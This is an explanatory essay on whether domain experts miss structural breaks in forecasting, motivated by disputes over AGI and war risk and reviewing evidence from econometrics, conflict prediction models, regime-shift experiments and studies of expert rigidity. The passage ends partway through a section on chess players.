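# Do domain experts miss structural breaks? The forecasting evidence

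## What is the claim about experts and structural breaks?

The claim is that domain experts miss structural breaks. A structural break is a change in the process that produces events, so that past frequencies no longer describe it. Specialists learn how events in their field usually go, and that knowledge helps them forecast while the causes of those events stay the same. After a break, according to the hypothesis, specialists go wrong by relying on that knowledge, while well-informed outsiders who are less attached to the old pattern adjust sooner.

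The claim has three parts: specialists miss structural breaks, generalists miss them less, and the specialists' errors are predictable, usually towards expecting too little change. Some of these can be true without the others. Breaks may be so hard to see that everybody misses them, and then replacing a specialist with a generalist would not improve the forecast. Or generalists may do better on average while specialists err in both directions, some expecting too much change and others too little. A reader would then have reason to prefer the generalists' forecast, but no reason to adjust a specialist's forecast towards more change.

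The claim has some urgency because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some AI analysts expect AI to change what causes wars, so they use the claim to discount security specialists' estimates of the risk of war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be decisive even against a rival's nuclear deterrent, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilizing AI developments could raise the odds of great-power conflict. Security specialists tend to sound calmer. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. *International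 Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from general observations about war and concludes that AGI's military advantages are easy to overstate. If AGI changes how wars start and end, observations drawn from earlier wars may be the wrong place to start. Other fields have decades of forecasting evidence on whether specialists usually go wrong in such a position.

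### Specialists, generalists and base rates

A domain expert, or specialist, is someone who has trained and works in the field of the forecast. Researchers need a rule for deciding who qualifies, and the rules are rough. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues counted forecasters as experts if they had postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. They would have preferred a test of knowledge, something like a doctor's board examination. If experts chosen by the looser rule forecast poorly, that could mean that expertise doesn't help, or that some of the people who qualified didn't have much of it.

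A generalist is a well-informed forecaster working outside any field of their own. A specialist on uranium enrichment becomes a generalist when asked about secession in Canada. A superforecaster is a generalist with a top accuracy record in earlier forecasting tournaments, where many people give probabilities for the same questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, which included both experts and superforecasters. Organisers pick superforecasters for past accuracy and specialists for credentials, so superforecasters may do better in such comparisons because of how they were selected, not because they stand outside the field.

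Both groups rely on base rates. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a chosen class of past cases. The choice of class matters a good deal, as the African record of coups shows below.

### A break or a rare shock?

A surprising event can be a rare shock, which comes from a process that has not changed, or the result of a structural break, which is a change in the process itself. Africa in Fact's *Instability in Africa's Coup Belt* counts nine attempted coups in Guinea-Bissau since independence from Portugal in 1974, or roughly one every five or six years. Another attempt there would be a rare shock, and a forecaster who had put the chance at 17% for that year would not have made a mistake. A break would look more like this hypothetical case. A country's army has stayed out of politics for thirty years when the government, losing to an insurgency, gives the generals control of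 the police, the borders and the interior ministry. Two years later they depose the president. A forecaster who said 1% because of the thirty quiet years was using a rate that stopped applying when the army's role changed.

An extreme outcome such as a coup can be an unlucky draw from an unchanged distribution, often called a "Black Swan", or the first ordinary draw from a new one, and on the day the two look much the same. *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, by the economists Hendry and Mizon, explains that they differ in what follows. Extreme draws from a stable process seldom come in succession. For outcomes at least ten standard deviations from the average, the chance of two in a row is below one in 10,000, whatever the distribution's shape, provided its variance is finite and the draws are independent. After a shift in the average (a location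 shift), outcomes that would have been extreme under the old distribution keep coming because they are ordinary under the new one. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires more outcomes, which arrive slowly for coups and wars.

Whether Africa's recent coups mark a structural break is still open to argument, because the answer depends on which earlier period is used as the base rate. Successful coups fell from 15 in the 1990s to eight in 2001–2010 and six in 2011–2020, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Coup culture returns to Africa*. There were then 11 between 2020 and the end of 2025. If coups arrive independently at the pace of 2001–2020, the chance of 11 or more in six years is about 1 in 250, so the recent count looks very much like a break. At the pace of the 1990s, the chance is about three in ten, and the count needs no special explanation.

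Coup specialists also disagree about whether the underlying process has changed. Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, argue that plotters' incentives have changed because foreign governments now punish coups lightly and the public has become more supportive of army rule. In Benin, that support rose from under 11% in the survey round that ended in 2013 to about one in three. Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, looked at an earlier stretch of the same wave of coups and attributed it to coincidence among countries already prone to them. But Singh thinks that norms against coups have eroded and will keep weakening, which is also a change in the process. The two sides mostly disagree about whether one coup encourages the next.

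It can take generations to tell whether the pattern of wars has changed. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the "long peace" since the Second World War against a model in which nothing has changed. In that model, which goes back to the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, new wars begin at a constant average rate and their death tolls follow a power law, a distribution in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. Nineteen large wars, defined as those in the top quarter by battle deaths (at least 26,625), began between 1823 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. But about 62% of the histories Clauset simulated from the unchanging model contained a quiet spell at least as long and as peaceful. The current pattern would need to last roughly another century before conventional statistics could distinguish it from luck. Clauset rules out a dramatic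 change after 1945, but not a smaller one.

Others do find a break. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, detected changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. The best estimate in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) is 1950, though 1939 and 1965 remain likely candidates. Part of the disagreement is over whether to adjust deaths for population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), raw battle deaths give little sign of a decline, but adjusted deaths make the years since the Second World War look more peaceful. Clauset objects that population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to fall. The newest analysis, in *Pi-Change* (2026), also puts breaks at the two World Wars, but its method started from 1914 and 1939 as likely dates, so it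 is weak independent confirmation.

Eighty years later, statisticians have not settled whether 1945, the most famous candidate for a break in the history of war, was a real one. A specialist who kept expecting great wars at the old rate after 1945 may have missed a break, or may have judged the odds correctly while the world avoided such wars by luck. Any list of "breaks that the experts missed" will include at least one case with this ambiguity.

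### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is never plainly wrong, whatever happens, so comparing forecasters takes a scoring rule. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and squaring the gap penalizes confident errors heavily. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

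Under this rule, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and considers announcing some other figure, q. The expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². It is lowest when q is 0.7, so any other forecast gives a worse score on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, and Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, regard the property as critically important for encouraging careful forecasts.

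A Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose ten countries out of a hundred will have a coup in the next decade. A forecaster who says 10% for every country is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A second forecaster says 60% for exactly the ten countries that will have coups and 40% for the other ninety, which is perfect discrimination but poor calibration. The first forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.16, because lower scores are better.

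That ranking is awkward for someone worried about structural breaks, because they want a forecaster who can see when a particular country in a particular year is unlike the others.

### How a good average hides the failures

In March 1884, US Army sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. He later claimed an overall accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate.

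The Brier score has the same problem. Suppose there are 200 questions about whether something will change, and four resolve yes. The no-change forecast, which always predicts that things will stay as they are, gives every question 0%. It misses every change but scores 0.02, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. A more alert forecaster who gives 50% to all four real changes and to twelve questions where nothing happens, and 0% to the rest, also scores 0.02. With a thirteenth false alarm, this forecaster scores worse than the no-change forecast despite having given every real change a 50% chance.

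Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote a parable about this. A volcano has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting in any year. The queen punishes vulcanologists who raise false alarms and promotes those who always say it will not erupt. After five hundred years, nobody at court reads the lava anymore. The story is a thought experiment, not evidence about real experts, but it suggests why a profession might drift towards predicting too little change, because over any ordinary career the people who never raise an alarm have the better record.

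Experts in real professions also have an incentive to be too alarmed. Tetlock and colleagues point out that experts gain from making their subject seem important, so specialists in nuclear proliferation might be expected to overpredict the spread of nuclear weapons. The reasoning alone doesn't establish whether this incentive is stronger than the one that makes specialists too calm.

Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on hard cases when most cases are easy. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) describe outbreaks in previously peaceful countries as a key difficulty in forecasting conflict, because they are rare and therefore hard to predict. Someone who names last year's war zones every January will be right most of the time but will miss these outbreaks.

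### What a fair test needs

Forecasters have to record their probabilities before the event, on questions with a clear answer. Memory and reputation can't replace these records, since almost anyone can find an old remark that sounds prescient. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", under which a person who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. They concede that some of their own questions, such as which countries would become declared nuclear powers, were open to dispute.

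Specialists and generalists also have to answer the same questions, because Brier scores depend heavily on how often the event happens. A specialist's 0.15 on civil wars cannot be compared with a generalist's 0.05 on elections. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock's project asked both groups the same questions about changes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, then waited until 2022 to score the longest-range forecasts. The later analysis covered only things that change in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, which is rare enough to make a no-change forecast tempting but common enough to provide some changes to score.

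A test must also include enough breaks, and counting questions can make a forecaster's record look better than it is. The collapse of the Soviet Union settled questions about borders, alliances, leaders and armies all at once, so a forecaster who got thirty of those right had predicted only one break. If a test contains three breaks and one group predicts two while the other predicts one, the groups differ by a single event.

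A test of whether experts miss structural breaks also has to count false alarms. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster, who used all the available information, with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every ideal forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times higher over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but lower on the largest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). Public argument about experts mostly considers only the extreme outcomes. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, attention went to the economists who had predicted it, and few people asked how many other crises they had predicted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters have an incentive to exaggerate them. Even with a full set of forecasts, sorting them by what later happened biases the comparison.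 Researchers therefore need to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the answers, and to score the years without change as well as the years with it.

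## Why do forecasts based on past frequencies fail when causes change?

Anyone who forecasts from past frequencies assumes that the process behind the old events will also produce the next ones. Hendry and Mizon distinguish three reasons why the outcome may be a surprise. Intrinsic variation is the ordinary scatter that remains after a forecaster has used all the available information, as with the roll of a die. Instance unpredictability comes from rare shocks. A forecaster could in principle know how likely they are, but not when they will come or how large they will be. Extrinsic unpredictability comes from a structural break that nobody anticipated.

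Only a structural break makes a sound model err in the same direction period after period. After a break shifts the average, the forecasts stay too low or too high until somebody changes the model. Ordinary scatter puts outcomes above the forecast about as often as below it, so the errors cancel out. A rare shock can do great damage, but another seldom follows immediately.

If the average is μ today and μ* tomorrow, today's best forecast will miss by μ* − μ on average, however much the forecaster knows about today. Under a standard theorem, the best forecast from a given body of information has an average error of zero, and a forecaster with less information is less accurate but still unbiased. Hendry and Mizon point out that the proof uses the same distribution for the day of the forecast and the day of the outcome, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

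### Good models that fail and poor ones that don't

It is natural to blame a failed forecast on a poor understanding of the causes. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that this is usually the wrong diagnosis. In a simplified form of their model, a quantity y depends on several causes:

y = θ + β₁(z₁ − κ₁) + β₂(z₂ − κ₂) + … + noise

Here θ is the long-run average of y, each z is a cause, κ is that cause's average level, and β is how strongly y responds to it. Suppose a forecaster knows only half of the causes. The forecasts are less precise, but the missing terms average out to zero, so the forecasts are unbiased and do about as well in future as they did in the past.

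Suppose another forecaster has found the exact equation, with every cause in it, and θ then moves to θ*. The forecasts will miss by θ* − θ on average until the estimate of θ changes. If instead every β and every κ changes while θ stays the same, the forecasts become noisier but have no systematic error.

So this kind of failure comes from a shift in the average rather than from ignorance of the causes, and even a specialist who knows the causes well isn't protected from it. Many standard economic models are especially vulnerable because they assume that the economy returns to an equilibrium, so after a shift they keep pulling the forecast back to the old one.

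### When the average moves from 2 to 5

Take an invented series, say the number of border clashes a year between two countries, which averages 2 and then moves to 5. One forecaster always predicts the old average. Another makes a no-change forecast, which here means repeating last year's number. Without any scatter, their forecasts look like this:

| Year | Outcome | Old average | Error | Last value | Error |
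|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Neither forecaster predicts the change, but the one who expects a return to 2 is wrong by 3 every year from the third onwards, while the one who repeats the last value is wrong by 3 only once.

If a series has some scatter, repeating the last value is less accurate in quiet years than using the old average. Suppose each year's number varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. In quiet years the old average has a mean squared error of 1, and the last value has one of 2 because it includes last year's random deviation. After a shift of 3, the old average has an error of 10 (3² plus 1), while the last value's error returns to 2 within a year. Repeating the last value therefore adds 1 to the error in each quiet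 year and reduces it by 8 in each year after the break. Castle and colleagues call methods of this kind robust and describe them as insurance. Whether they are worth using depends on how often breaks come and how large they are.

People who rely on base rates update them as new cases arrive, but this helps only slowly. After twenty years at 2 cases a year and ten years at 5, the average of the whole record is 3, still 2 below the current rate. Averaging only the last few years would reach the current rate sooner, but the estimate would be noisier.

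Hendry and Mizon tried a robust method on Japan's exports, which collapsed in the global recession. They fitted a model that forecasts annual export growth from its own past values, using data up to June 2008, and then forecast each month to June 2011. The model's forecasts were too high while exports were falling and too low while they recovered. The robust version added 95% of the latest monthly change to the latest figure. Its typical error was about a fifth smaller (0.098 against 0.124), although it overshot at the turning points. On the calmer data before the crisis, its typical error was nearly twice the original model's.

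This may also explain why simple methods do so well in forecasting competitions. Clements and Hendry, in earlier work cited by Hendry and Mizon, argue that these methods won because they adapt quickly after breaks, and that nobody had entered a complex model built to do the same. Many people have instead concluded that simplicity itself is the advantage.

### What it takes to see a break coming

Robust methods work only once the break appears in the data. In *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011) list six requirements for predicting a break. The break must be predictable, and relevant information must exist and reach the forecaster in time. The forecaster also needs a model that uses the information, a workable way to choose that model, and forecasts accurate enough to act on.

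Castle and colleagues illustrate the conditions for forecasting a break with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Later research showed that the stress in the fault had been measurable, but nobody had that information beforehand. After the earthquake, sensors like those already in the Pacific could have warned the coasts, but the Indian Ocean had none. For economics, they admit they have no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting a break before it occurred.

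Such forecasts fail partly because the cause of a break often lies outside the information that specialists normally use. Economists had explained Britain's demand for money by prices, incomes and the interest people gave up by holding it. Then the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on sight deposits, and the old relationship no longer held. Following banking legislation might have given an economist some warning, but watching prices and incomes would not have.

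The example gives some support to the idea that outsiders can see what specialists miss. But the person most likely to have understood that Act in advance was a banking lawyer, a specialist in another field rather than a generalist.

### The same break in probabilities

Most forecasts about war and politics are probabilities of yes-or-no events. A structural break can reverse the ranking of two forecasters even if neither changes their forecasts. In this invented example, one forecaster always says 5% and another always says 30%. The table gives their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

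| True rate of the event | Always says 5% | Always says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

The first forecaster looks much better while the true rate is 5%, and the second looks much better after it rises to 30%. Neither has learned anything or shown any skill in telling one case from another.

If the true rate is r and the forecast is p, the expected score is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². The first part is the same for everyone, so the forecaster whose figure is closer to the true rate does better. The halfway point between forecasts of 5% and 30% is 17.5%, so even if the rate tripled from 5% to 15%, the person who had always said 5% would still score better. If a record contained equal numbers of cases from before and after a rise from 5% to 30%, both forecasters would average 0.16. The result of such a comparison can therefore depend on when the record starts and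 stops.

Forecasters also take a while to notice that a probability has changed. The last-value rule helps little because the last value is only a yes or a no. Over ten independent cases, the chance of three or more events is about 1% at the old rate and about 62% at the new one. So even after a sixfold increase in risk, a forecaster has a nearly 40% chance of seeing two or fewer events.

### A model of political instability that got worse

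Political science has a well-documented case of a good model that later did worse. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, working for a CIA-funded task force, set out to identify which stable countries would fall into civil war, lose their democracy or see central authority collapse. For each of 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003, they compared the affected country two years before the outbreak with three stable countries from the same region and year.

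The researchers had expected to need a complicated model, but four variables were enough: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than thirty times higher in partial democracies split by winner-take-all factions than in full autocracies. The model correctly classified just over 80% of both the outbreaks of instability and the stable cases.

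Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst could have forecast outbreaks with the model from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to estimate each year's risks. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years earlier. The model also put 81% of the stable cases outside that fifth. Most of its warnings were still false alarms, as expected with such rare events. About 7% of the cases in the riskiest fifth led to an outbreak, compared with 0.3% of the others.

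In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) reassessed the model and found that its predictive power varied substantially over time. It peaked in the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test and was relatively poor in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not alone account for the decline, although they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with a model of nonviolent uprisings and another of armed conflict, and concluded that the drivers of instability change over time.

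Some of the decline may be a return from an unusually good decade, since with about twenty outbreaks in a decade, each one moves the success rate by about five percentage points. The original test was also easier than a real forecast, because 17 of its 21 outbreaks were in the data that Goldstone and colleagues used to choose their variables. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole decline because the other two models had similar results.

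This case also differs from the series that moved from 2 to 5. If instability had become twice as likely everywhere, the model would still have ranked the countries in the right order, and doubling its forecasts would have fixed them. Instead, the model became worse at picking out the countries at risk, which is called a loss of discrimination. To fix that, a forecaster has to work out which countries are now at risk and why. Repeating the last value does not help either, because every country in the test was stable to begin with.

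### Countries where nothing has happened yet

Newer conflict models have much more data and computing power, but they still often miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, has run two competitions for such models. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most entries in the first competition did worse on common measures than a no-change forecast, and that even very sophisticated models tended to miss these outbreaks. The no-change forecast missed them too, but it scored better because little changes in most months. In the project's data, 87% of monthly country records show no deaths.

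Training a model to minimise its average error does little to encourage forecasts of new wars. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains that the reward for predicting an outbreak is too small compared with the penalty for false alarms. The paper's own model uses only past deaths, so it cannot forecast fighting in areas that have had none recently. The paper suggests scoring models separately on active and new conflicts, with a large reward for predicting the new ones. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) adds that models which extrapolate past violence also cannot predict when an existing conflict will end.

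These models are still useful because wars tend to continue in the same places. VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023, according to ReliefWeb (2025). It also revised its forecasts quickly, more than doubling its projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 in a single month as security there deteriorated. That revision is valuable to an aid agency already working in Sudan, but it came after conditions had begun to change, much as the last-value forecaster moves to 5 after the first 5 has arrived.

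To warn of new wars, researchers need information that changes before violence starts. Mueller and Rauh looked for it in more than four million newspaper articles. Hegre and colleagues expect some gain from forecasting a full range of outcomes instead of a single number. A model can then report a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a country where the most likely number of deaths is zero. Adding more of the background indicators that most researchers use may not help much. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) finds only a minuscule signal in them and argues for finding new ones. According to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), forecasting systems are currently much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when conflict will erupt.

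### Whose error is it, and which way does it go?

This arithmetic is the same whoever makes the forecast. If the true rate has risen to 30%, a generalist and a specialist who both say 5% get the same expected score of 0.2725. The error comes from carrying an old average forward. Specialists would do worse than other people only if they used that method more, or kept using it for longer, and the theory doesn't show whether they do.

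After a break, a forecaster who keeps using the old average will expect too little change. This gives some information about the direction of the error, but not enough to support the claim about experts. Correcting the forecast requires knowing that a break has happened and whether the average went up or down, and past frequencies alone can't show either before the break. Castle and colleagues, writing about economic breaks, warn of very wide margins of error on whether a break will occur, when, how large it will be and even its direction.

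The instability data show how easily a forecaster can misjudge the direction of a change. Goldstone and colleagues counted 28 outbreaks from 1985 to 1994, the decade in which the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, and 21 from 1995 to 2004, when there were more countries where one could occur. The drop is small enough to be due to chance. Even so, an analyst in 1994 who expected a more dangerous world and raised every country's risk above the old rate would have done worse, on average, than one who kept the old rate.

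## Does expertise make people slower to notice change?

After a break, specialists would do worse than other people if they held on to the old average for longer. People in general sometimes miss real changes and sometimes react to changes that aren't happening. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives an example of each mistake. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method, concluded that the technology was changing fundamentally, and put significant resources into the method, but the change never came. Massey and Wu ran experiments to find out when people make each mistake.

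### Red balls and blue balls

In the first experiment, forty people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw coloured balls from one of two bins. The red bin held mostly red balls and the blue bin mostly blue ones. Each round had ten draws and started with the red bin. The computer could switch to the blue bin before any draw, but it never switched back. Participants couldn't see the switch, but they knew the chance of one and the mix of colours in each bin. After every ball, they gave a probability that the switch had happened. Their pay followed a rule like the Brier score, so honest answers paid best.

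Massey and Wu varied the probability of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and how different the bins were. In the noisiest version, the red bin was 60% red and the blue bin was 40% red, so a single ball was weak evidence of which bin it came from. In the clearest version, the red bin was 90% red and the blue bin was 10% red.

Participants had all the numbers they needed, so there was a correct answer to compare theirs with. It comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that the red bin is 75% red, the blue bin is 75% blue, the chance of a switch is 5%, and the first ball is blue. A blue ball has a 75% chance of appearing if the switch has happened and a 25% chance if it hasn't. The probability of a switch is therefore

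(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 0.0375 / 0.275 ≈ 0.14

Before the second draw, the computer has another chance to switch, which raises the probability from about 14% to 18%. If the second ball is also blue, the same calculation raises it to about 40%.

The correct probability of a switch after seeing only two blue balls can differ greatly between settings, as this table shows.

| Bins | 2% chance of a switch per draw | 20% chance of a switch per draw |
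|---|---|---|
| Noisy (60/40) | 7% | 52% |
| Clear (90/10) | 65% | 96% |

Someone who answered 60% every time would greatly overestimate the chance of a change in the noisy, stable setting and greatly underestimate it in the clear, unstable one.

Real participants were less rigid, but they erred in the same way. In the clearest and least stable setting, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but they raised it by 12. In the noisiest and most stable setting, they raised it by 2 points when it should have risen by about 6. The shortfall was therefore 11 points in the first setting and about 4 in the second. Massey and Wu found underreaction in eleven of the twelve settings. They claim that people underreact most when change is likely and the signals are clear, and react relatively more, sometimes too much, when change is unlikely and the signals are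 noisy.

Massey and Wu call their explanation "system neglect". People respond mainly to the signal (the colour of the ball) and too little to the system that produced it (the mix in the bins and the chance of a switch). An employer makes the same mistake by focusing mainly on how glowing a letter of recommendation is and too little on whether its writer is a good judge.

Participants in these experiments gave too little weight to one base rate, the frequency of change itself. This differs somewhat from the claim about experts, which is that they trust past frequencies too much. The direction of the participants' error also depended on the setting. Correcting someone else's forecast for system neglect requires knowing how likely a break is and how clear the evidence for it is, and people in a dispute about war or AGI disagree about both.

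### Does practice help?

Participants in the first study faced a new setting in every round, so they had little chance to learn any one setting. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students a single setting for twenty rounds and revealed at the end of each round when the switch had happened. The students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for following Bayes' rule and $8.00 for answering 50% every time.

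Practice helped only modestly. Measured against Bayes' rule, 131 of the 240 students improved over the session, which is not clearly different from chance. Most of the improvement came when the bins were very different from each other. System neglect was strongest in the first four rounds, but in the last four the differences between settings still mostly matched the theory's predictions. In the noisiest and most stable settings, these students did overreact.

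Li and colleagues attribute the uneven learning partly to how well the lesson of one round applied to the next. They found the way of responding that would have earned the most in one round, then tested it on other rounds with the same setting. In one example with clear signals and rare switches, the best response to one round earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80 in the others. In another example with a less clear signal and more frequent switches, the average was 22 cents, and in the worst round it lost 64 cents.

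*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, by Wang, Wu and Wu, repeated the original task with thirty people in a brain scanner and again found system neglect. Participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were about 4%, and a 10% chance as if it were about 7%. George Wu is an author of all three studies, so this isn't an independent replication. However, Li and colleagues cite other researchers who found similar patterns in time-series forecasts and pricing decisions.

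eLife published the reviewers' comments alongside the paper, and one reviewer doubted the explanation. The reviewer suggested that participants might have pulled each stated chance towards the average of all the chances they had seen, which would also turn 1% into 4% and 10% into 7%. Some might have ignored the stated numbers, and others might have reached the right answer and then shaded it towards 50%. Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 experiments had dealt with most such worries. In one of those experiments, Massey and Wu had picked sequences from different settings that shared the same correct answer, and people's answers still differed in the predicted way, which shading towards 50% can't explain.

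The reviewer's first suggestion is harder to dismiss. In Li and colleagues' experiment, each student saw only one setting and so had no range of values to average. The pattern still appeared, so averaging within the experiment can't fully explain it. But the pattern was weaker than in 2005, so averaging may explain part of it. Under any of these explanations, people distinguish too little between situations where change is likely and those where it isn't.

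### Bridge players and accountants

The students in these experiments had no relevant expertise. Psychologists have tested the effect of expertise by changing the rules of a task for people who knew the old rules well.

In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play a modified version of the game against a computer. Some changes affected only how the game looked. Others were deeper, such as a change to the bidding, the auction before each hand is played (Wiley, 1998, *Expertise as mental set*). Novices had more trouble with the changes in appearance, and experts had more trouble with the deeper ones. The usual explanation is that experts have practised their procedures until they are automatic and hard to stop.

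The experts in this experiment still beat the novices at the modified game, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) point out in *Inflexibility of experts*. People often cite the experiment as evidence that expertise makes people rigid, but a player can lose more from a change and still be better. If a deep change takes an expert from 90 to 70 and a novice from 50 to 45, to use invented scores, the expert has lost four times as much and is still the better player. The claim about structural breaks requires the specialist to do worse than the generalist after the change, which did not happen in this experiment.

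Bilalić and colleagues also object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which the player is no longer an expert. This is a fair criticism of a test of expertise, but it matters less here because a structural break also leaves specialists with deep knowledge that is partly out of date.

The study of accountants comes closer to showing that experts fall behind. Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991), in *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced tax practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Each participant read a decided tax case and then worked on a new problem. If the two were analogous, participants could apply the case's lesson to the problem. In the first experiment, participants applied only a little of what they had read, and the experts applied no more or less than the students.

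In the next two experiments, Marchant and colleagues tried to help participants apply what they had seen. In one, participants worked through the earlier case in a way that should have made its lesson easier to use, and in the other they received several analogous cases. The help worked for the students but backfired for the experts, which the researchers had not expected. When they went back over the answers, they found that it had backfired among the more experienced practitioners, who seemed to have a well-practised rule of their own that the extra help brought to mind. The less experienced practitioners responded to the help as intended.

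Wiley's simpler summary is that expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a new rule that disqualified some standard business deductions. That summary matches what the claim about experts predicts, but the groups did not differ without the extra help, and the explanation came after the result.

Experts may also do badly when something interrupts their usual way of working, whether or not anything else has changed. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainee doctors did better if they first read an accurate list of the symptoms in the picture, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse. The list changed only how the doctors got their information. The accountants might have had trouble for the same reason.

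A follow-up to the tax study found no sign that experts were especially rigid. In *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument* (1993), Marchant, Robinson and colleagues gave 63 graduate students and 38 professionals three tax cases to read before a new problem. For some participants, one case resembled the problem only on the surface and another shared its underlying structure. Both groups made good use of the structurally similar case and almost no use of the superficially similar one.

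Other studies of this kind have had mixed results. One found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, supposedly because their work had taught them to see it differently. A more controlled replication found that people with experience of handling liquids were better at it. In Wiley's own experiments, people solved word puzzles in which knowledge of baseball suggested a wrong answer, and those who knew more about baseball did worse. Their knowledge did put them at a disadvantage, but Wiley designed the puzzles to mislead them, and solving word puzzles isn't part of baseball expertise.

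### The chess move that hides a better one

People can become stuck in a method after using it only a few times. In a classic experiment, people used the same long method to solve five puzzles about measuring water with jugs. They then tried a puzzle that a simple method could solve but the long one could not. Of this group, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five puzzles.

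Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in strong chess players, whose skill could be measured from their results. They set up a position with two ways to force checkmate: the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that players learn early, and a less familiar three-move sequence. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

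| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not asked |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Club players, well above average | – | 63% |
| Club players, above average | – | 13% |
| Average club players | – | 0% |

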